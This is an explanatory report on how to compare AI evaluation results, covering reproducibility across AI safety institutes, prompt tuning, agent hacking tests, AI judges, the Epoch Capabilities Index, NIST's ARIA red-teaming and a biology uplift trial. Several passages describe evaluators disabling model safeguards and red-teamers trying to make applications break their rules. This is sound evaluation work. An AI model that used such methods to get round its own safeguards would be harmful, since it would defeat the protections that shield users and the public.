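Most public bodies will have to choose between AI systems using test results that someone else produced. Suppose vendor A reports 85% on a SNAP benchmark and vendor B reports 88%, but only B's system could search the web. These results can't show which system is better, because A might have gained more than three points from searching. They can still show that both systems meet a contract's minimum of 80%, if the contract allows searching and searching wouldn't make A worse.

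Two results are therefore *comparable* for a particular claim if the differences in how evaluators obtained them are not enough to make that claim wrong. Results can support a claim about which system is better without supporting a claim about how much better it is. In another invented case, system A gets 18% of cases wrong and system B gets 26% wrong, but the AI judge overlooks half of each system's errors. The reported scores are therefore 91% and 87%. A still ranks first, but its reported lead is four points when its actual lead is eight.

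### Repeating a test in another laboratory

A result is *repeatable* if the same evaluator gets much the same result with the same set-up, and *reproducible* if a different evaluator does. A repeatable result may not be reproducible, as three government institutes found in late 2024.

The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Their network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reported the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. After sharing their code and logs, they traced the gap to how their programs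 extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its replies. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

| Institute | GSM8K after corrections | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

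Singapore could probably have repeated its original test many times and got about 90% each time. The result would have been repeatable but wrong, and only a comparison with another laboratory was likely to reveal the mistake.

Even after the corrections, the UK's GSM8K score was 1.6 points below the US score. Both institutes put the same questions to the same model, so an unlucky sample of questions can't explain the gap. The US and Singapore had used the same eight worked examples, so the UK's choice of examples may explain part of it.

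The institutes deliberately let their SQuAD2.0 results differ to see how much the prompt mattered. The US spent extra time improving its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the UK. If each institute had tested a different model, many readers would have concluded that the US had the best one.

Two laboratories can also get different results because they are testing different versions of the same model. Companies that host a model may run a compressed version or limit how much text it can read. In its guidance of July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such versions can have materially different capabilities. It recommends a small trial run first to check whether the results are broadly in line with published scores.

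### What has to stay the same

Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should always grade every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but they may vary the prompts and settings depending on the purpose of the test. A test of how models respond to a particular prompt should use that prompt for all of them, while a test of what each model is capable of may need a different prompt for each, because a model can do badly on a prompt that doesn't suit it.

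*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, such as by rewording the instructions, adding tools or allowing more computation. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is, while too much adjustment to one set of questions makes it look stronger.

The two disagreements in the 2024 exercise fit this rule. The institutes had to resolve the differences in how they extracted answers on GSM8K, because a correct answer should count as correct in every laboratory. The different prompts on SQuAD2.0 were legitimate, but the scores measured different things: how well the model does with little help and with a carefully written prompt.

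The rule builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US guidance on automated benchmarks. According to the Network, NIST's document can help protocol designers aim for comparability, external validity (testing under conditions like those of real use) and cost control. These aims can conflict. For example, a benefits office that tests each chatbot with its vendor's own instructions gets more realistic results, but they are less useful for comparing the underlying models.

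NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The Network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. A tender that requires compliance with AI 800-2 should therefore specify the January 2026 draft.

### A common prompt or the best prompt for each

The rule is harder to apply when the two kinds of comparison give opposite answers, as in this invented case:

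| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for both | 60% | 65% |
| Best prompt found for each | 72% | 68% |

If the benefits office has already written its instructions and will not change them, the first row applies and B is the better choice, provided the evaluators used the office's own prompt. A prompt they picked for convenience would be less relevant, and one that somebody developed while working with B would favour B.

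If the vendor will tune the instructions for whichever model the office chooses, the second row is more useful and A is the better choice. A regulator who wants to know whether either model can exceed a danger threshold of 70% also needs the second row, because A exceeds it there but not with the common prompt.

A's vendor might prefer to compare A's 72% with B's 65%. Both figures are accurate, but only A's benefits from tuning, so the comparison can't support a ranking of the models. A's 12-point improvement also shows how heavily it depends on wording, which may make it a poor choice if caseworkers will be writing their own questions.

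A fair comparison of best performance also requires similar effort on each model. Suppose evaluators try 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions and report the best score, which will partly reflect luck. If the model's true score is 65% and luck varied independently from prompt to prompt, the best score would be about nine points too high on average. The prompts share the same questions, so the real error would be smaller, but it could still exceed A's four-point lead.

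To prevent this, the Network advises evaluators to choose prompts on one set of questions and report scores on another. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final test. The benefits office might split its 200 cases into 5, 145 and 50. But 50 cases are too few to confirm a lead of four points, since the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about nine points. The office might do better to tune on fewer cases and test on more. The Network accepts that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

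### Tools, attempts and computing budgets

Evaluators of AI agents also have to decide which tools to provide, how many attempts to allow and how much computation to pay for. The Network's guidance focuses on simpler automated tests, although it says many of its practices apply to agents too. Members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

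The Network measured the effect of several of these choices in its third joint exercise, in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models, labelled E and F, on 79 hacking puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 from a harder one, Cybench. The institutes first used the same settings, with ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then changed one setting at a time.

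Scores depend heavily on how many of the ten attempts at each puzzle must succeed. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, so its score would be 57 percentage points higher if one success were enough than if all ten were required. For Model E, the difference would be 49 points. As with attack success rates, either rule can suit a particular purpose, but evaluators have to apply the same one to both models.

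Doubling Model E's limit to 5 million tokens hardly improved its success rate on Cybench, although it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Model F often stopped early and reached the limit in only 19% of its failures. On Intercode, F solved more than half of the puzzles within 125,000 tokens, a faster start than E's, although E tended to do better overall. A very small budget might therefore have favoured F.

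Removing either the Python tool or the command-line tools had no significant effect. The two overlap, and both programs remained installed on the test machine, so the models had other ways to do the same work. Two results can sometimes be compared even if a tool was missing from one run, but evaluators have to test this first. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random, lowered E's success rate but not F's. (UK AISI's online summary reverses the two models.) Using one temperature for both could therefore have put E at a disadvantage.

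These models were fairly weak by current standards. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that more capable models may make better use of extra tokens. It recommends trying several limits on a comparable model, then setting the limit above the point where more tokens stop helping. It also reports that faults in the test machines affected 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so some scores may be too low.

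The reasoning about prompts carries over to each of these settings:

| Setting | To choose a system for everyday use | To find out what each model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The tools that come with each product | Any tools that a capable user could add |
| Attempts | As many as staff would make, often one | As many as a determined user could make |
| Computing budget | What the buyer would pay per case | Enough that more would hardly help |

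When a test compares two AI products, one may score higher because it has better tools. This doesn't matter to a buyer, who gets the tools along with the model, but it would undermine a claim that one model is more capable than the other.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed the right-hand column more closely. In this joint evaluation, the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with leading US models. They disabled the safeguards on the closed US models to reduce refusals. One test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most capable models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

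Kimi K3's single success shows that it can carry out this attack. If the earlier tests had the same token limit, the results also support ranking it below the model with seven successes, because two equally capable models would differ this much only about 2% of the time. The difference between six and seven successes is too small to rank those two models.

The results also don't show which model would be most useful to a criminal. The institutes had disabled safeguards that the public versions of the US models have, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The order might be different under the conditions a criminal would face.

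### The same grader may not grade equally

Using the same grader for every result is hard, especially when the answers are in different languages. The Network's second exercise, completed in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members produced over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran the main tests. An AI judge marked the replies in every language, and people from the participating institutes then marked them too.

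The judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. A difference in results between two languages could therefore come partly from the judge, even though the same judge marked both.

In results published by Japan's institute, human markers judged 81 of one model's replies to 400 Japanese prompts unacceptable (20.3%), compared with 30 of the other's (7.5%). The judge found only 41 and 11 (10.3% and 2.8%). It ranked the models correctly but reduced the gap from 12.8 percentage points to 7.5. If a regulator had allowed up to 15% unacceptable replies, the worse model would have passed on the judge's marking but failed on the human markers'.

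Markers can also apply the same rubric differently. A prompt about disabling copyright protection produced similar replies in English and French, but only the French marker thought the reply detailed enough to act on. Canada's team translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong, then judged the replies by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid under Canadian law. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies.

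The human markers could see which model had produced each reply and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced them. The organisers kept the judges' verdicts separate in the third exercise, which also tested agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. One AI judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Seah and colleagues found that the judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. An evaluator who relied on either judge could have underestimated the agents' safety in Mandarin compared with other languages.

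### How often laboratories have checked each other

Few of the Network's published results compare one laboratory with another. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each member's documented role in the three exercises. The leading institutes ran the models every time, while many of the others translated prompts, marked replies or analysed results. Two members, Canada and Kenya, have no documented runs, though the reports may have left some out.

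Even institutes that ran models did not always check the same result. In the second exercise, Australia and Japan did rerun tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. But in the third, France used a different model for its variation, and the three institutes in the hacking tests divided the work of changing the settings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a later project by Singapore and South Korea on 12 routine office tasks, which was also a way to share expertise. UK AISI and CAISI published one joint set of results for Kimi K3, so their evaluation compares models rather than laboratories. The 2024 exercise, with three institutes and one model, remains the clearest evidence of how far official evaluators can differ.

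After that exercise, members began to agree on more of the set-up in advance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that they used common prompts and software from the start for the second exercise's cybersecurity tests, which saved time in reviewing the results. Sharing software makes results easier to compare, but any mistakes in it can affect every institute's results. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original program in 2024, they might all have recorded scores of about 90% on GSM8K and taken their agreement as confirmation. A second laboratory provides a stronger check if it first writes its own code from the agreed protocol, then compares results and investigates any differences.

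## Putting different tests on one scale

Matching procedures don't help when two vendors used different tests. Suppose vendor A reports 73% on one SNAP benchmark and vendor B reports 50% on another. B's system could still be better if its test was much harder. To find out, someone has to *link* the two tests, which means expressing their results on a common scale. Educational researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because pupils in different schools and years take different exams.

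### Four kinds of link

*Linking Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, 1992) distinguished four kinds of link between tests, and the measurement researcher Robert Linn published a similar list in 1993. The table lists the kinds from strictest to loosest.

| Kind of link | What it requires | What it allows people to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two tests with the same content, format and reliability | Either score can replace the other for any purpose |
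| Calibration | Two tests of the same ability, which may differ in length, difficulty or reliability | Both scores estimate the same ability, though one may be less precise |
| Projection | Two tests of different abilities, and a group that took both | A similar test-taker would probably score about this much on the other test |
| Moderation | Score distributions to match, or judges who agree on standards | Two results count as equivalent for a stated purpose |

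Linn called projection "prediction" and divided moderation into two types. In statistical moderation, a result in the top tenth on one test counts the same as a result in the top tenth on another. In social moderation, judges look at samples of work from both tests and agree on which levels deserve the same grade.

The benefits office could equate two sets of 200 cases if it built both to the same plan and one turned out slightly harder. A short version with 20 cases would measure the same ability but could only be calibrated to the full test. The difference matters when the office sets a pass mark. If the mark is 80%, a system that gets 75% of cases right in the long run has about a 6% chance of passing the 200-case test but about a 41% chance of passing the 20-case one.

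Projection works in one direction at a time. Suppose scores on a legal reasoning benchmark and the office's SNAP test correlate at 0.8. A system two standard deviations above average on legal reasoning then has a predicted SNAP score 1.6 standard deviations above average. Predicting legal reasoning from that SNAP score gives 1.28 standard deviations above average, not 2, so the prediction can't be used as a conversion table. The prediction also depends on which systems took both tests, and may fail for a new system with unusual training.

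Mislevy warned against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. A few years later, the US Congress asked for something close to that kind of comparability.

### Why American school tests could not share a scale

In 1997 American politicians were arguing about a proposed voluntary national test for schoolchildren. According to the National Research Council's *Executive Summary*, supporters said only a new test would make results comparable across the country, while opponents suggested linking the tests states already used. Congress asked the council, which advises the government on science, whether existing state and commercial tests could be put on one scale, and whether they could be linked to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what pupils know.

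The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) concluded that neither was feasible for the full range of tests. Statisticians can compute a link between almost any two sets of scores, but the problem was what the linked scores would mean. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) compares test scores with temperatures. One formula converts Fahrenheit to Celsius for everybody because both scales measure the same thing, but the school tests often measured different things.

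In an interim report, the National Academies, the council's parent body, noted that the tests differed in content, format and the ages they were meant for. States also had different policies on testing pupils with disabilities or limited English. Even the most widely used commercial tests, which looked more alike, had significant differences. If one state's mathematics test is mostly arithmetic and another's is mostly geometry, a conversion from the first to the second that is right for the average pupil will overestimate the score of a pupil who is good at arithmetic and weak at geometry, and underestimate the score of a pupil with the opposite strengths.

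Tests also had different consequences. When a school's reputation depends on one test, teachers prepare pupils for it, and scores on that test can rise without a similar rise on other tests. Any earlier conversion between its scores and those of other tests is then out of date. AI developers create the same problem when they tune their models to a popular benchmark.

The council found that two tests similar in content, format and use can be linked for some limited comparisons, and it left policymakers to decide how much imprecision they would tolerate. Its findings concern individual children, for whom a wrong conversion could be serious. Someone following general trends in AI can tolerate more error, but a buyer choosing between two closely matched systems probably can't.

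### Item response theory

The usual method of calibrating tests is *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. The model that Keller and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, with one difficulty for each question, is a simple member of this family. A common extension adds a *slope* for each question:

chance of a correct answer = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

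The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and the slope sets how quickly that chance changes around that point. According to a reader's comment on *A benchmark is a sensor*, a blog post about measuring AI, psychologists call the slope "discrimination" because a question with a steep slope sharply separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it.

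Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so two people can be compared even if they answered different questions. However, the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Separate analyses can therefore produce numbers that look comparable but aren't. Cook and Eignor's *IRT Equating Methods* describes procedures for putting such results on a common scale.

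### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to AI models, but treat each benchmark as if it were one question. They use average scores because many evaluators don't publish results question by question. Their formula is

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The formula gives each model a single capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, since a model that can do one can probably do most of the others. Epoch AI uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, and some of its staff coauthored it. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses this and describes the index itself as an independent product.

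The formula can settle the two vendors' dispute from the start of this section. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A's has a difficulty of 0 and B's has a difficulty of 2:

| | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 73% (actual) | 27% (predicted) | 1 |
| System B | 88% (predicted) | 50% (actual) | 2 |

System A's 73% corresponds to a capability of 1, because σ(1 − 0) is 0.73. Its expected score on the harder test is σ(1 − 2), or 27%. System B scored 50%, so its capability equals the difficulty of the harder test, which is 2. B therefore ranks above A, even though its raw score is lower and the two systems have never taken the same test.

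### How much overlap the tests need

The example took the tests' difficulties as given, but in practice analysts have to estimate them using results from models that took both tests. Suppose a third system, C, scored 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. On the formula's scale, these scores place C one unit above the easier test's difficulty and one unit below the harder test's, so the two difficulties are two units apart.

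Relying on a single connecting system is risky. If C had been trained on the easier test's questions, it might have scored 88% on them. The estimated gap between the tests would then be three units instead of two, and B's estimated capability would rise from 2 to 3 even though B's answers had not changed. Using many connecting systems reduces the effect of an error like this, unless most of them share the same fault.

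Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Relaxing this rule gave similar results overall but more outliers. Under the current rule in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Scores near the extremes are less useful because a model that gets 99% could be slightly or far too good for the test. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

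Anthropic has its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the research group, explains that too few results connect Anthropic's private benchmarks with the public ones. Anthropic's scores therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch's, although both use the same method and the same name for it.

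Overlap also doesn't correct for differences in how the tests were run. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but takes other results from outside sources that may have given different models different tools. When a model had several results under different settings in the dataset for the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used the highest. This probably favours models that people have tested more often.

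### What kind of link the index is

Mathematically, the index is a calibration, which requires all the tests to measure the same ability. But the benchmarks in the 2025 paper include solving competition mathematics problems, repairing software and working out where a photograph was taken. Putting them on one scale is a true calibration only to the extent that a single general ability explains performance on all of them.

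Using the index to predict a particular benchmark score is more like projection. The prediction relies on how earlier models' scores were correlated, so it may be wrong for a model with an unusual mix of skills. The index doesn't equate the benchmarks, since an employer wouldn't accept a good score on locating photographs in place of one on repairing software.

The case for the index therefore depends largely on how well it predicts. Ho and colleagues checked this by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a tenth of the data, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing scores. The predictions explained about 86% of the variation (an R² of 0.864). The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about ten percentage points. A version that replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, predicted equally well, so the exact shape of the curve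 hardly matters.

This is a good result for such a simple formula, but it is less impressive than 86% sounds. The data cover models from 2023 to late 2025, and it is easy to predict that GPT-5 will beat a small model from 2023. A ten-point error is also larger than many of the gaps buyers care about. And the check involved missing scores on benchmarks where other models had already been tested. The formula could not predict scores on a new benchmark, such as one the benefits office had just written, until several models in the index had been tested on it, because its difficulty could not be estimated before then.

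### What five points mean

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The five-point gain is therefore a quarter of the distance between those two models, or three to four months of progress at the pace of that period.

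Ratios between scores on the index are meaningless because its zero is an arbitrary point, like zero degrees Celsius. Fable 5.2 leads 174 to 169, so its score is 3% higher, but this doesn't mean that it is 3% more capable. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that the index has no maximum.

Nor does it mean that Fable 5.2 will score five percentage points higher on a given test. Epoch gives two benchmarks as examples: WeirdML, which sets machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which sets visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. Moving from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected score by ten percentage points on WeirdML and by 24 on ARC-AGI. Applying the formula to the two leading models gives very different gaps. The last row is an invented benchmark with a difficulty halfway between them:

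| Benchmark | Slope | Difficulty | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 145.4 | 87% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 145.4 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Invented benchmark | 0.21 | 171.5 | 37% | 63% |

The five points will make almost no difference if the benefits office's cases are easy for both models, but the difference could be very large if the cases are at the limit of what current models can do. The office can't tell from the index which is true, because nobody has placed its cases on the scale.

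Readers also need to check that two index scores come from the same edition. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166, three points below its November score. Epoch updates its data as results come in. It has also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with Astra's older score would give Fable a lead of eight points instead of five. A regulator that used the index to set a threshold would have to name an edition, because an update could otherwise move an unchanged model across the threshold.

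The new method produces a 90% interval for each score and the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that the order is wrong. They estimate a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities depend on the index's assumptions, including that "more capable" means the same thing for every kind of task.

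### Is there a single ability?

Lee's analysis gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company that chose a coding assistant by the general index would have picked the model with the weaker software score, even if there were a 99% probability that Astra was more capable overall.

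Older data show how far apart two skills can be. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores on a set of competition mathematics problems, the OTIS Mock AIME, for models released up to September 2025. Three of them had almost exactly the same index score:

| Model | Index | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025 preview) | 138.57 | 73% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 138.58 | 64% |
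| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.59 | 40% |

The formula predicts the same mathematics score for all three. Their actual scores differ partly because of the settings. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 69% with a budget for extended reasoning, 29 percentage points higher than without one, but its index score rose by only two points. A buyer who needed a model for mathematics would have learned much more from the mathematics column than from the index.

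Ho and colleagues found similar patterns between companies. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, the photograph test. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. In a separate analysis, which Ho and colleagues cite, Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for the main patterns in much the same data. The strongest roughly matched general capability. The next was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham called "Claudiness".

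A single scale is even harder to defend when it includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to the data and points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty rating can be right for both. The post therefore tries a version that gives every test-taker four ability scores instead of one. Until a version like that has been validated, officials should not read any number on the general index as "human level".

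Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index's assumption that ability is a single number is false. They chose it for simplicity, to see whether the simplest version would be informative, and concluded that it was because the single number still predicts most benchmark scores well. They also tested the index against METR's *time horizon*, which measures how long people take to do tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. The index predicted time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is useful support, but weaker than it looks, because both measures rose quickly over the same period and almost any two measures that do so will be strongly correlated.

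The result may also depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues accept that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, much as counting a criterion twice would in a tender. But when they repeatedly dropped random sets of benchmarks, the estimated pace of progress stayed fairly stable. The median was 0.54 units a year on the paper's scale, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend is therefore more reliable than the ranking of any two models with similar scores. Ho and colleagues also suggest that users with particular needs choose their own benchmarks or give more weight to the relevant ones.

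That reply works well when the index is used for its original purpose, tracking AI progress over years in which individual benchmarks become too easy. It also reasonably supports using the index to rule out models that are far behind, but it is much less convincing as a case for using the index to choose between the leaders. No index covers benefits advice, so the benefits office could use the general one to draw up a shortlist, but would then have to test those models on its own cases.

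## Comparing results from different kinds of evaluation

Suppose the benefits office receives three evaluations of the same chatbot: a benchmark score from the vendor, a report from hired red-teamers, and the results of another county's trial with caseworkers. These evaluations don't measure the same ability, so linking methods can't put their results on one scale or convert an attack success rate into a caseworker's accuracy. But all three may help answer the same question, such as whether residents will get correct advice. The office has to decide what to believe when the results conflict, and how much more confident to be when they agree.

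### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST ran all three kinds of test on the same applications in the pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each attempted at least one of three scenarios: a TV guide that had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a meal planner that had to respect users' diets, and a travel planner that had to avoid inventing facts.

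These scenarios stand in for more serious risks. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes a spoiler as a kind of privileged information, so testers can use spoilers to study how well a model keeps secrets without exposing anyone's private data. NIST still has to establish how well these scenarios predict the real risks.

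Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, a program sent it a short script of three to eight prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip. Trained annotators then answered the same questions about conversations from all three levels. NIST did not tell them which level a conversation came from, though attacks are often easy to recognise. Red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. Since the application and the annotation scheme stayed the same, differences between levels should come mainly from how people or programs questioned the application.

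NIST combined all this using *measurement trees*, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes and applies to three of the applications. The data came from 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. The bottom level of a tree contains the individual answers, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers mean more risk. Each higher level summarises the numbers below it using a rule chosen by the designers.

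For the travel planner, the annotators' answers about the red-team conversations averaged 3.52 and the red-teamers' own answers averaged 2.24. The mean of these two figures is 2.88, the score for red-teaming. Field testing scored 2.36 by similar steps. Model testing scored 0.72, from the annotators alone, because a script can't fill in a questionnaire. The overall score is the highest of the three. NIST (2025) published these results:

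| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score comes from red-teaming for the travel planner, field testing for the TV guide and model testing for the meal planner. Anyone comparing only the overall scores in the bottom row would be comparing three different kinds of test. NIST also warns that comparisons between the columns aren't meaningful, because each column has a different application and task.

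Taking the highest score makes sense for safety because it prevents good results at two levels from hiding a bad result at the third. But it also means the least reliable level can determine the result. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the meal planner's high scores in model testing came from small samples and directly determined its overall score.

The choice between median and mean also affects the scores. Field testers' answers about the TV guide gave scores of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0 on five questions. The designers used the median, 5.00. If they had used the mean, 3.33, the score for field testing would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.46, and red-teaming would have set the overall score, at 3.55.

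### Where the levels disagreed

The meal planner did much worse in the scripted test than with people. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may respond poorly to single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble real use.

NIST's detailed scores make the first of these unlikely to be the main one. On the five questions that annotators answered at every level, the meal planner averages 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red-teaming and 2.84 in field testing. The annotators, not just the users, thought it did better with people. The script seems a more likely cause. One of its eight prompts is a complaint that the ingredients don't include cheese, and others begin "Actually, this is what I meant". If the program sent these without the earlier conversation, the application lacked the context needed to interpret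 them.

The TV guide shows the opposite problem. Field testers gave it a perfect score of 0 for spoilers, while annotators recorded rule violations in the field conversations (3.26). This may be partly because the rules also forbade withholding harmless information, which testers would not have reported as a spoiler. But someone who hasn't watched a series may also not recognise a spoiler. Similarly, residents who don't know the SNAP rules may not notice wrong answers, so a satisfaction survey could make a benefits chatbot look more accurate than it is.

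Greenberg and colleagues say the trees don't yet account for measurement uncertainty, and they use the trees to describe applications, not to rank them. NIST also chose which questions would count towards the score after testing, and wants to settle this at the design stage in future. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* adds that the programme doesn't certify products. In the same article, Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, says a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system. The lower rows of the trees were far more informative than the overall scores in the pilot, which supports his view.

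### From a biology test to a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Before then, as METR points out, AI companies could cite scores below those of experts as evidence that their models posed little biological risk. Once models passed that point, many people worried that a novice with a chatbot could do dangerous laboratory work. That conclusion relies on three premises:

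- the test covers the knowledge that the laboratory work requires
- a lack of knowledge is what holds novices back
- novices can get the knowledge from the model and use it

All three have to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 51% chance that all three were.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the conclusion directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core series that models how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff who assessed the results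 didn't know who had used AI.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (about 0.97–1.60) |
| Estimate for a typical task of this kind | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The first row is the outcome the researchers chose in advance, and it shows no sign of a benefit. The interval for cell culture is an approximation from the published counts. For the last row, the researchers used a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They fitted it after seeing how few people had finished.

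These results leave open whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner. The evidence fits anything from a modest disadvantage to a sizeable benefit, but not the very large benefit that the test scores had led many people to expect.

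### Which premise failed?

The trial's records cast doubt on the assumption that the test covered the necessary knowledge. Participants got usable instructions for cell culture, but on a cloning task the models frequently suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but its requests were correct about as often.

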